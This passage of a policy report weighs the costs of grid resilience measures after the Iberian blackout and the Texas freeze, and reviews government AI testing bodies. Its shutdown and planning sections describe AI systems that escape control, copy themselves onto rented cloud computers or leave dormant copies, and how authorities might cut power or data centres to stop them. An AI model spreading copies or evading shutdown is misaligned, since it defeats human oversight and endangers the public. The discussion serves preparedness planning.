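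Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped, but operators had connected only about 58 per cent of their capacity at 12:32, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand, which took too long, the report found. Load shedding started as planned but could not stop the collapse, because it corrects a shortage of power. It also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

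Bialek found that Spain had enough inertia on the day of the blackout, although many people blamed the large share of wind and solar power, which provides little inertia. The experts' simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid in step with the rest of Europe. Portugal and Great Britain already use wind and solar plants to control voltage, but Spain did not. A government that had spent heavily on inertia would have bought the wrong protection. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* points out that blackouts have hit grids that run on every kind of fuel, sometimes even where operators followed good practice.

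### How a grid restarts

Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers therefore carry out a black start, beginning with the few stations that can start alone, usually hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators. Each station first supplies a small area, called an electrical island. Operators add customers gradually, because adding too many at once can make a small island collapse. They then match the frequencies of neighbouring islands and join them. A country whose neighbours still have power can also rebuild its grid from the border inwards.

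Spain and Portugal used both methods. Eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30, about three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. But attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units would not start, telephones failed at power stations and local network companies, and uncontrollable solar panels unbalanced the islands. Portugal's high-voltage network was working again by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports restoring 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00.

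Recovery took less than a day largely because the blackout had damaged little equipment. In Ukraine, Russian attacks keep destroying equipment. On 13 October 2026, missiles and drones badly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power (Global Rift, 2026, *The War on the Grid*). Repeat strikes hit equipment before crews can finish repairing it (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*). Restart drills are of limited use when equipment is destroyed, so a country facing such attacks needs spare parts.

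Large power transformers are the hardest parts of the grid to replace. They raise voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near customers, and factories build most of them to order. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Power Magazine reported that by mid-2025 the wait was 128 weeks, or 144 weeks for units that connect power stations to the grid, and that power transformer prices had risen 77 per cent since 2019. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

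### What outages have cost

Economists often price an outage by the value of lost load, which is what each undelivered megawatt-hour would have been worth to customers. *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* (Golding, Kumar and Mertens) estimates this value at $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms and $117.60 for households. In February 2021 Texas was short of about 14 GW for 70.5 hours, which cost $4.3 billion by the paper's figures. Early estimates of the total damage from the freeze and the outage ranged from $80 billion to $130 billion.

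The low figure is surely too low. It values a household's electricity at about the retail price, although heating is worth more than that on a night of severe frost. It also leaves out at least 111 deaths. The high figures overstate the losses caused by the outage, because some pipes would have burst in the cold even with the power on.

These numbers are still good enough to test whether weatherproofing pays. Golding and colleagues expect such cold about once a decade, so a loss of $4.3 billion justifies spending up to $430 million a year to prevent it. They estimate that protecting new oil and gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year. Equipping all 162 gas power plants would cost up to $95 million once, or about $10 million a year over a decade. Together, these measures would cost at most $210 million a year and would pay for themselves if they prevented half the loss.

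*Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization* (Gruber, Gauster and colleagues, 2021) gives a higher estimate of about $450 million per GW to protect gas plants and their fuel supply. Protecting 15 GW, slightly more than the average shortfall in 2021, would cost $6.75 billion, or about $440 million a year if spread over 30 years at 5 per cent interest. If that prevented half the loss from a freeze every ten years, it would pay for itself once a single outage cost $8.8 billion. Insured losses in 2021 were between $10 billion and $20 billion, though the cold alone caused part of them. At $80 billion an outage, the benefits would be about nine times the cost. Weatherproofing in Texas therefore very probably passes the no-regrets test, by a margin that depends mainly on the value placed on households' loss of heat and power.

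Assuming one freeze a decade also looks reasonable. Gruber and colleagues simulated the 2021 power system under 71 years of past weather and found nine severe shortfalls, the worst in 2021. They found no sign that severe freezes were becoming rarer as the climate warmed.

The 2025 Iberian blackout cost much less. CaixaBank Research put Spain's loss at under €400 million, the government at up to €800 million (Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025)), and the main business lobby at €1.6 billion, or 0.1 per cent of annual output (Insurance Journal (2025)). None of these figures includes the cost of deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the following two days, with a range of 28 to 300, and no clear excess in Portugal. Valuing each life at an assumed €3 million would add about €500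 million, more than CaixaBank's estimate of the economic loss.

Together, the economic loss and the deaths are valued at between €0.9 billion and €2.1 billion. If Spain could expect such a blackout every 20 years, preventing it would be worth €45 million to €105 million a year. That would pay for better settings and regular drills but not for rebuilding the network. The same calculation is hard to do with Ukraine's losses, because nobody knows how often another country should expect a war.

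### Measures and their costs

Several remedies for the Iberian failure are cheap. Grid operators can switch shunt reactors automatically. Regulators can require wind and solar plants to respond to voltage, and can check that generators do not disconnect too early. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as already technologically deployable. Most of the cost of the experts' recovery measures is staff time. They recommend realistic black-start and island tests every three years, joint exercises at least as often, and voice and data links between operators and the main generators that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network.

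Texas had a similarly cheap fix available. In 2021, power cuts stopped many of the wells, processing plants and compressors that fed gas to power stations, so generation fell further. Gas production dropped 45 per cent in four days, and 38 of the state's 176 processing plants shut down. Golding and colleagues suggest that operators identify these sites in advance and keep their power on during cuts, which requires little more than a list of the sites and a way to keep them connected.

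Segmented control networks limit what an intruder can reach. A utility separates the computers that operate substations from those in its offices, and divides the control network into zones with guarded connections between them. In December 2015, hackers who had entered three Ukrainian electricity companies through office computers remotely opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. Better separation would have made the attack harder, and manual switches kept the outage short, so a utility should pay for both, though the cost depends on the age of its equipment.

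Backup power reduces the harm from a blackout whatever the cause. In Portugal, a 77-year-old patient died when a mechanical ventilator's battery ran out and emergency help was late (Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026)). A 16-hour battery would have covered even the longest cuts in Spain, and supplying one to each such patient costs far less than changing the grid. Most large hospitals already have generators, so extra money there should go on fuel and regular testing. Water companies may still need generators, since the Texas outage contaminated water supplies. After the October attack, the head of Ukraine's grid operator advised businesses and households to get their own sources of power.

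Spare transformers cost more. The US Department of Energy put the price of a large unit at $2 million to $7.5 million in 2012, and after the recent increases $10 million is a reasonable assumption. The Texas estimate of $4.3 billion is about $4,400 per megawatt-hour, so a town that is short of 10 MW loses about $1 million a day. A spare that ended the shortage ten days sooner would repay its price. But most single failures cause no shortage because grids have some redundancy, so a spare is valuable mainly when several transformers fail together.

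A government that builds a stockpile during a shortage takes transformers from utilities that need them now. It could avoid some of this by placing long-term orders for standard designs, which would give factories a reason to expand. Much of the money would not be lost if no disaster came, because utilities could use the spares to replace the many transformers near the end of their working lives, then order new spares. The cost is then mainly interest and storage, perhaps half a million dollars a year per unit, which makes the stockpile a low-regret measure.

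### What AI changes

AI makes grid repairs slower and more expensive because data centres need the same equipment. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap between transformer supply and demand, according to the Johns Hopkins study, and a disruption to trade would raise the shortfall to 25 per cent (Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Yury Dvorkin, the study's lead author, told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid data-centre developers who can pay extra for speed, and that customers pay for this through their bills.

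Data centres could also help a strained grid by postponing computing that is not urgent, moving it to another site or running on their own batteries, as *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* (2025) proposes. A regulator could make this a condition of connecting a new data centre, which would be much easier than imposing it afterwards.

AI-assisted hackers might attack many utilities at once. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), George Franco, a retired US Army officer, notes that the United States usually recovers from disasters by sending help from unaffected regions. Simultaneous crises would leave fewer regions able to help. They could also leave a country with no working neighbour from which to restart its grid. Regions that can run disconnected from the wider grid, and staff who can operate equipment by hand, are therefore worth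 more than past outages suggest.

### Preparing for an emergency shutdown

A society that can manage without computing or power for a time may also be better able to stop a dangerous AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Authorities could respond by shutting down data centres, then communication networks and, in the worst case, factories and electricity. Cutting the power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so leaders might hesitate too long. Gruetzemacher argues that they would be more likely to act if they knew the harm would be manageable, and that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to escape control.

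Let H be the harm from a shutdown, L the loss it would prevent, and q the probability that the alarm is real. A shutdown is worthwhile when qL exceeds H, or equivalently when q exceeds H/L. If a shutdown would cause harm of 100 and prevent a loss of 1,000, leaders should act if they think the alarm is more than 10 per cent likely to be real. If preparation reduces the harm to 40, the threshold falls to 4 per cent, so they can act earlier and on weaker evidence.

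This assumes that somebody notices the danger in time, a problem that Gruetzemacher sets aside, and that the shutdown works. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI systems are confined to data centres. But a capable system might have spread to consumer devices or other countries, and Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could restart when the power returns.

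The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day and cost Spain at most 0.1 per cent of its annual output, but a shutdown to find and remove every copy of an AI system could last weeks. That would require far larger stocks of food and medicine than a one-day shutdown, which batteries and 24-hour radio links would make bearable.

Cutting the general power supply is also a clumsy way to stop AI, since data centres usually have their own generators. Disconnecting the data centres directly would do less damage, so it is more useful to prepare essential services to run without the internet or cloud computing. Ordinary resilience measures sometimes increase dependence on the cloud. *For the US and the free world, security demands a resilience-first approach* (Sizeland, 2025) describes how Ukraine moved critical government systems to cloud servers before the 2022 invasion, with help from Amazon and Microsoft.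 This kept ministries working under bombardment, but a shutdown of data centres could have cut off those systems.

Making shutdowns less disruptive also makes mistakes and abuse more likely, because a government could cut off networks after a false alarm or to silence opponents. Intruders could also try to trigger any remote shutdown system. For power stations, Gruetzemacher proposes a physical control that people operate on site and that no cyberattack alone can bypass.

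The argument mainly strengthens the case for funding measures that already pay for themselves, such as manual switches and independent communications. It is a separate reason to keep paper records, local copies of data and other offline backups for services that now rely on the cloud.

### Why utilities have not already done it

The usual explanation for why power companies haven't weatherproofed voluntarily, even if it is worth the money, is that most of the benefit goes to other people. Evidence from the Texas freeze supports this. A generator that kept running could earn at most $9,000 per megawatt-hour, but Gruber and colleagues calculate that the outage cost society about $87,000 per megawatt-hour. Owners of plants that failed risked only minor fines and damaged equipment, while customers lost their heating.

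That is only part of the explanation, because Gruber and colleagues found that weatherproofing was profitable on average even for the generators. Over 30 years, the first GW of protected gas capacity would earn about $1.06 billion and cost about $450 million. But the income depended on rare freezes, so there was a 16 per cent chance of losing money on the first GW and a 36 per cent chance on the tenth. An investor who required a 5 per cent return would protect 15 GW, while one who required 10 per cent would protect only 7 GW. Some owners had probably also overestimated how much cold their plants could withstand, since the previous comparable freeze was in 1989.

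The objection still matters when deciding who should pay, because a grant for work that a company would have done anyway just gives it money. A rule that applies to every generator costs the government little, and customers pay for the protection through their bills. Texas left weatherproofing voluntary after a freeze in 2011, then passed laws requiring it in June 2021 after a larger one. Spain had rules on voltage support, but generators that fell short faced no financial consequence. Public money is better spent on things that no company can easily charge for, such as hospital backup, joint drills and transformers that several utilities share.

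### What would be ready in time

The transformer waits below come from industry surveys, and the other lead times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage settings and automatic switching | Low | Months to two years | No-regrets |
| Restart drills, tests and independent communications | Mostly staff time | Months to a year | No-regrets |
| Weatherproofing in Texas | $95 million to $440 million a year | One or two years for plants, longer for wells | No-regrets |
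| Segmented networks and manual controls | Varies by utility | One to three years | Probably no-regrets |
| Backup power for hospitals, water and home patients | Moderate | Months for batteries, a year or more for large generators | Probably no-regrets |
| Spare large transformers | About $10 million each | Two and a half to four years | Low-regret |

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029, new transformers would come too late or nearly too late. One ordered today would arrive in May 2029 if the wait matched the 2025 average, and at the end of 2030 if the wait were four years. A government that expects AI this early should instead find out which spares already exist, agree how utilities will share them, and keep usable old units after replacing them. Drills, settings and home batteries would all be ready in time. Weatherproofed power plants would be too, but if severe freezes come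 once a decade, there is only about a one-in-five chance of one in the two winters the plants would have before the end of 2029.

Ten years is long enough for nearly everything in the table. New wells would gradually replace unprotected ones, and utilities could segment their networks as they renewed equipment. The main danger is putting off transformer orders until the shortage that the Johns Hopkins researchers expect around 2030.

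Over 20 years Texas could expect about two severe freezes, and its weatherproofing would very probably pay for itself. Spare transformers would gradually go into ordinary service. Drills, like a pathogen-warning network, would be easy to cut in quiet years, especially once the staff who remember the last blackout had retired. A legal requirement to test every three years, as the Iberian investigators recommend, would protect drills better than an annual budget would.

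## Technical expertise inside government

During this summer's football World Cup, health departments received sequencing results within hours but did not know how far to trust them. Officials face the same problem when they buy an AI tool that finds software flaws or approve a grid operator's software. Writers on AI policy usually use "technical expertise" more narrowly, to mean the staff who test advanced AI models. A team of such testers costs tens of millions of dollars a year, much less than grid transformers or vaccine factories. But its stand-alone benefit is the hardest to show of the four measures, and it depends on whether the team also helps with the government's ordinary software.

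### What the capacity consists of

In a typical test, an AI company gives a government team access to a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. The team gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and compares the results with those of earlier models. It then reports any weaknesses to the company, which can fix them before release, and to officials, who may need to warn hospitals or banks.

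To test AI models, a government needs staff who can design the tests and notice when a model is doing badly only because someone set it up badly. The staff need access to the models and enough computing power to run them many times. The government needs legal authority to obtain information, because a company may not want to share a model, an incident report or its safety plans. The staff also need a route to someone who can act on what they find.

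A government that has three of the four may get very little from them. Excellent testers cannot examine a model they have not received, and a legal right to safety reports is of little use if nobody in the office can judge their quality.

### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November. The United States set up its counterpart, now called CAISI, inside the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator as well as a source of expertise because it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

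| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very few, and no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Pay | Up to £240,000 for the top research post | Federal pay scales | Commission pay scales |
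| Power to compel companies | None | None | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| Results | Tests before release, widely used testing software | Joint tests with AISI, but no recent publications | Code of practice for AI companies |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. (The Trump administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most people still use the older name.) The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, therefore spends far less than Britain on checking their products. The British government has since promised AISI a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

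AISI has the best record of the three. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and that several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, other countries asked to learn from its work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). AISI has also measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed to between 4 and 7. A hospital's security team can use that figure to estimate how soon after a dangerous model appears anyone will be able to download something similar.

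Britain recruits technical experts into government partly by paying more than the civil service usually does. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offers £230,000 to £240,000 a year, while its *Director AISI* advert offers the head of the organisation £100,000 to £162,500. AI companies can still pay many times as much.

The EU AI Office has enforcement powers that the other two bodies lack, but it struggles to recruit and has published few test results. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that breaks the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Most of the companies it supervises are American, which limits what it can learn about their most advanced work. No government has built a body with AISI's staff and the AI Office's powers, though on paper that would be the obvious design.

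### The proposal for a larger CAISI

The best-known costed proposal would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP) repeated it in its August report and called it a minimum. The $84 million would roughly match AISI's budget before the extra £120 million. It comes to about $457,000 per employee, which would have to cover computing as well as salaries. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

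IFP thinks CAISI's independence and how it works matter more than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, and to place staff inside AI companies so the government learns of major projects early. CAISI would also organise outside testers and pay companies for safety work, for example by subsidising computing for their alignment teams, which try to make AI systems behave as intended. The CDC would rely on CAISI's evaluations for biological risks, the cybersecurity agencies for hacking, and the Treasury for finance.

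In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Congress would still have to provide the money through separate legislation.

Parts of the proposal could backfire. Staff who work inside a company may come to see its problems the way the company does, and an agency that pays a company for research has a reason to stay on good terms with it. These risks are reasons to require CAISI to publish its findings, but not to keep its funding at $10 million.

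### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, uses option value to argue that governments should build technical expertise before they know they need it. The argument starts from four assumptions: transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it; a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight; and institutions able to provide that oversight take years to build. If all four hold, a government that waits for clear evidence will have to regulate when it is least able to do it well.

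They therefore recommend holding back from detailed rules on how companies develop AI while preparing to write good ones. A government that followed them would:

1. require companies to publish their safety policies, and to send more sensitive information, such as incident reports, to an agency in confidence
2. protect employees who report serious dangers, and later have auditors check that companies follow their own policies
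3. test models itself and pay for independent testers
4. hire more experts than it currently needs, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency
5. write rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears, and let an agency update the definitions
6. impose stricter regulation only once the evidence calls for it

The fifth step addresses a mistake in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not already vetoed the bill, legislators would have needed a new law to correct the threshold.

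The first step can take very little effort. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required about five companies each to send it one email every few months with their safety test results and security measures. The companies asked for changes but accepted the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a law meant for defence production, and the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

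Winter and Bullock call their strategy radical because they think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on it. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify a measure's cost many times over. At those odds, a measure is worth funding if success is worth more than 20 times its cost, so spending $84 million a year needs a benefit of about $1.7 billion when it works. That is a modest benefit to expect if transformative AI is coming. But it does not justify unlimited spending, because few people can do the work and the thousandth tester adds much less than the tenth.

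Radical optionality is a hedge by the definitions used for insulation and weatherproofing. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled and transformative systems were clearly not coming. They are right that the measures would do little harm in that case, so the cheaper ones are low-regret.

They take seriously the objection that officials with more power to regulate will use it badly. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which, they argue, the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries against an American company over a contract. For this reason, they left wider emergency powers off their list. Skill in testing AI systems is harder to abuse than the power to shut a company down, and a government can build that skill without gaining that power. This may be why people who disagree about almost everything else in AI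 policy can support building it.

### Capability-based planning

Radical optionality gives a reason to build capacity early but not a way to decide which capacity to build. Defence planners developed capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do rather than from the most likely disaster. Officials who plan only for the most likely disaster can prepare thoroughly for the wrong one. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19.

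Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI. It works as follows:

1. Choose the kinds of crisis. They chose four: loss of control over an AI system, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
2. Vary the scenarios deliberately. For cyberattacks, they asked whether the harm was intended, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether a human approved the decisive action. Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and the planners look for a severe scenario to fit each.
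3. List what a government could do as pairs of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "models". They listed 65.
4. Judge each capability in each scenario. Does it apply? Could a competent government use it without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? Raters then score from 1 to 3 how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.
5. Pick a decision rule and see which capabilities it selects.
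6. Repeat the exercise when agreed warning signs appear.

Suppose planners consider a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would have to make the cloud company switch the machines off. If nobody can answer the last question, the government lacks a capability that it can build without estimating how likely the scenario is.

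Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 capabilities, a fifth of their list, and all but one needed preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government that had built half might be hardly better off than one that had built none. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a system's deployment, which suggests that coordination seldom stops a crisis by itself.

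Their "no-regret" rule is easy to misread. It selects capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm, but all of those scenarios are severe AI crises, and the rule ignores cost. A capability could therefore rank first and still be worthless in a world without such crises. The method is good at finding gaps in preparation for AI, but it cannot show that filling them would be worthwhile if transformative AI never arrived.

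Two of their recommendations cost almost nothing. A government can decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether officials know whom to call at AI companies and in allied governments. In both the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built those networks of contacts after the crisis had begun.

### What the expertise yields without transformative AI

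Governments buy a lot of software and often cannot tell whether it works. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. An $84 million team would pay for itself if its advice saved one dollar in every 1,200 of that. This seems achievable, but only if the team works on procurement, whereas IFP proposes that CAISI concentrate on the most advanced AI.

A technically competent buyer could catch serious faults in an AI model before using it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a model that hundreds of American hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. The hospitals could have discovered this by first running the model on their own past records. A small central team could do such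 tests once for a whole health service.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme was a more expensive failure. From 2015 the government clawed back welfare payments using an automated calculation that spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had earned a good wage for six months and then lost the job appeared to have cheated. The method was unlawful, and the government eventually refunded more than A$700 million. The program worked as its designers intended, and anyone who understood the calculation and the benefit rules could have seen the problem.

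In cyber defence, the same technical expertise helps a government decide which tools to buy and which warnings to believe. Britain has just committed £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, and someone will have to check whether its findings are real. Demand for ordinary AI advice is also growing. In July the Cabinet Office advertised for a director to promote and track the use of AI across departments, with a salary of up to £163,000 (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

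Few people can test the most advanced models, and any time they spend on hospital software takes them away from that work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and do not think it should lead the use of AI in public services. They suggest that AISI help write the requirements for firms that check AI products, and that the national accreditation service then certify the firms. Public buyers could choose from the certified firms, and AISI's staff would do a small part of the work. This division of labour is sensible, but it is only a proposal so far and would take AISI beyond its present remit.

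### Measuring it

According to Winter and Bullock, both the Sunak and Starmer governments judged AISI partly by how many researchers it hired from leading AI companies. Hires are easy to count and are a reasonable early sign, but they do not show whether the researchers achieved anything.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader measure with three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources a society can use straight after a shock, such as medical stockpiles or teams that respond to cyberattacks. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists. The assessor chooses indicators for each part, separately for cyber risks and for chemical and biological risks, and collects the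 data from statistics, questionnaires or experts.

A trial assessment of Australia's resilience, using public data, pointed to gaps in medical stockpiles, in the screening of purchases of dangerous materials, and in the government's own cybersecurity. But it could not show whether Australia's resilience was adequate, because there was no agreed standard to compare it with, and no cybersecurity index with usable detail was found. The assessment did not include an overall score.

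That was probably wise. One of their main sources on biological risk was the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for pandemic preparedness. An index of plans and institutions may not show whether anyone will use them, and both countries fared very badly in the COVID-19 pandemic that followed.

The framework also measures a whole society, and it captures the state's own competence mainly through rough proxies such as tax revenue as a share of national income. Judging a testing body requires more direct measures, such as how many leading models it tested before release, how long each test took, how many of its posts are vacant, and how many staff leave each year. The most informative measure is how often its findings led a company to change a model or a government department to change a purchase. A government could publish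 most of this at almost no cost.

### How it goes wrong

Hiring is the first obstacle. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, acknowledges, referring to AI, that the service "simply struggles to recruit in this field" (*Exceptions to recruitment on merit*). AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted expected a very different recruitment process (Civil Service Commission, *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). One way round the problem is to appoint people temporarily without the usual open competition, as AISI did in April 2025 when it appointed a head of testing for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Such appointments are quick, but this one expires in spring 2027, when forecasters with short timelines expect the work to be most urgent. Winter and Bullock blame hiring problems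 in Brussels on slow procedures and political pressure to balance the nationalities of staff.

Companies also hire people who know how government works. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about this, and House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) records her view that it was a clear conflict of interest. People who move between government and AI companies bring knowledge both ways, and AISI could not exist without recruits from those companies. But a government that pays much less than the companies should expect to lose people and plan to replace them.

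AISI's dependence on company goodwill became obvious this year. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to receive both Mythos and its successor, Fable, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham was asked about it in Parliament (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Later that month the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI regained access after 17 days.

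Seventeen days is short, but AISI had no legal remedy, and a British law might not have helped much against a White House request to American companies. The £120 million that followed in October pays for more testers and computing but does not guarantee access to models. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have a similar weakness, because it is to receive up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers in its 2024 manifesto, and this summer Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging the government to deliver them.

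CAISI shows how quickly politics can undo technical capacity. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

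ABC News reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which seems similar to the direct line that IFP recommends. Supporters think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Both could be right. A direct line is safer when the agency also has a duty to publish, a director protected from arbitrary dismissal, and a basis in law, and CAISI currently has none of these.

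The AI Security Institute (AISI) has fared better politically than many expected. According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, AI was not among Burnham's priorities when he was about to take office in the summer. In September his government made Jade Leung, who advised the previous prime minister on AI, vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, whose office published the letter the next day. Few technical bodies have such direct access to the prime minister. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026), by contrast, waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting.

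Decision-makers can hear good advice and ignore it. No well-documented case exists of a minister overruling AISI or CAISI on a technical finding, but this is weak reassurance because most such advice is confidential. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a better guide. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of averaging income did not fit the law. The government had the expertise it needed and went ahead anyway. More staff would not have changed the decision, but publishing the advice might have.

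### Early, middle and late worlds

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029, a country starting from nothing has little time to build technical expertise. AISI published its first pre-release test of a model, jointly with its American counterpart, in November 2024, a year after Sunak announced the institute. It had generous funding, unusual freedom to hire and the prime minister's support, so two years is more realistic elsewhere. Expanding an existing body is faster. Congress could multiply CAISI's budget in one year, though the hiring would take longer. The quickest steps need hardly any staff: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, reviving the rule that asked companies for an email every few months, and extending the contracts of testers whose appointments are about to end. Technical expertise is most valuable if transformative AI arrives this early. A government that could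 afford only one new body should probably choose a small team with guaranteed access to models over a large one without it.

If transformative AI is ten years away, governments can train people instead of competing for the few who already have the skills. They can also establish their institutes in law, which they will need to do because CAISI's past year shows what a single administration can do to an agency without legal protection. The tests will become outdated quickly. Testers will also need advanced AI to examine advanced AI, so the computing budget may have to grow faster than the salary budget.

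If transformative AI does not arrive within 20 years, whether the spending was worthwhile will depend on what the staff do. A body that only tests the most advanced models for catastrophic dangers would have some value, since AI already helps criminals, but its stand-alone benefits would probably not justify $84 million a year. Such a body is a low-regret measure if it is small, but a large one is a hedge. A team that also checks the AI systems hospitals and welfare offices buy would probably pay for itself and so count as a no-regrets investment. It would also be harder to abolish, because departments would notice the loss of its help.

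## Measures called no-regrets that depend on when AI arrives

The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists a large team that only tests advanced AI models as a low-regret measure, but such a team is a hedge, because its value depends on when AI arrives. Other entries on such lists have the same problem. Clark counted chip factories and power stations among his "no regret" actions, and IFP also lists export controls, highly secure data centres and technology for checking international agreements. General strategy papers use the phrase too. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) ends with several "no-regret" steps for the United States.

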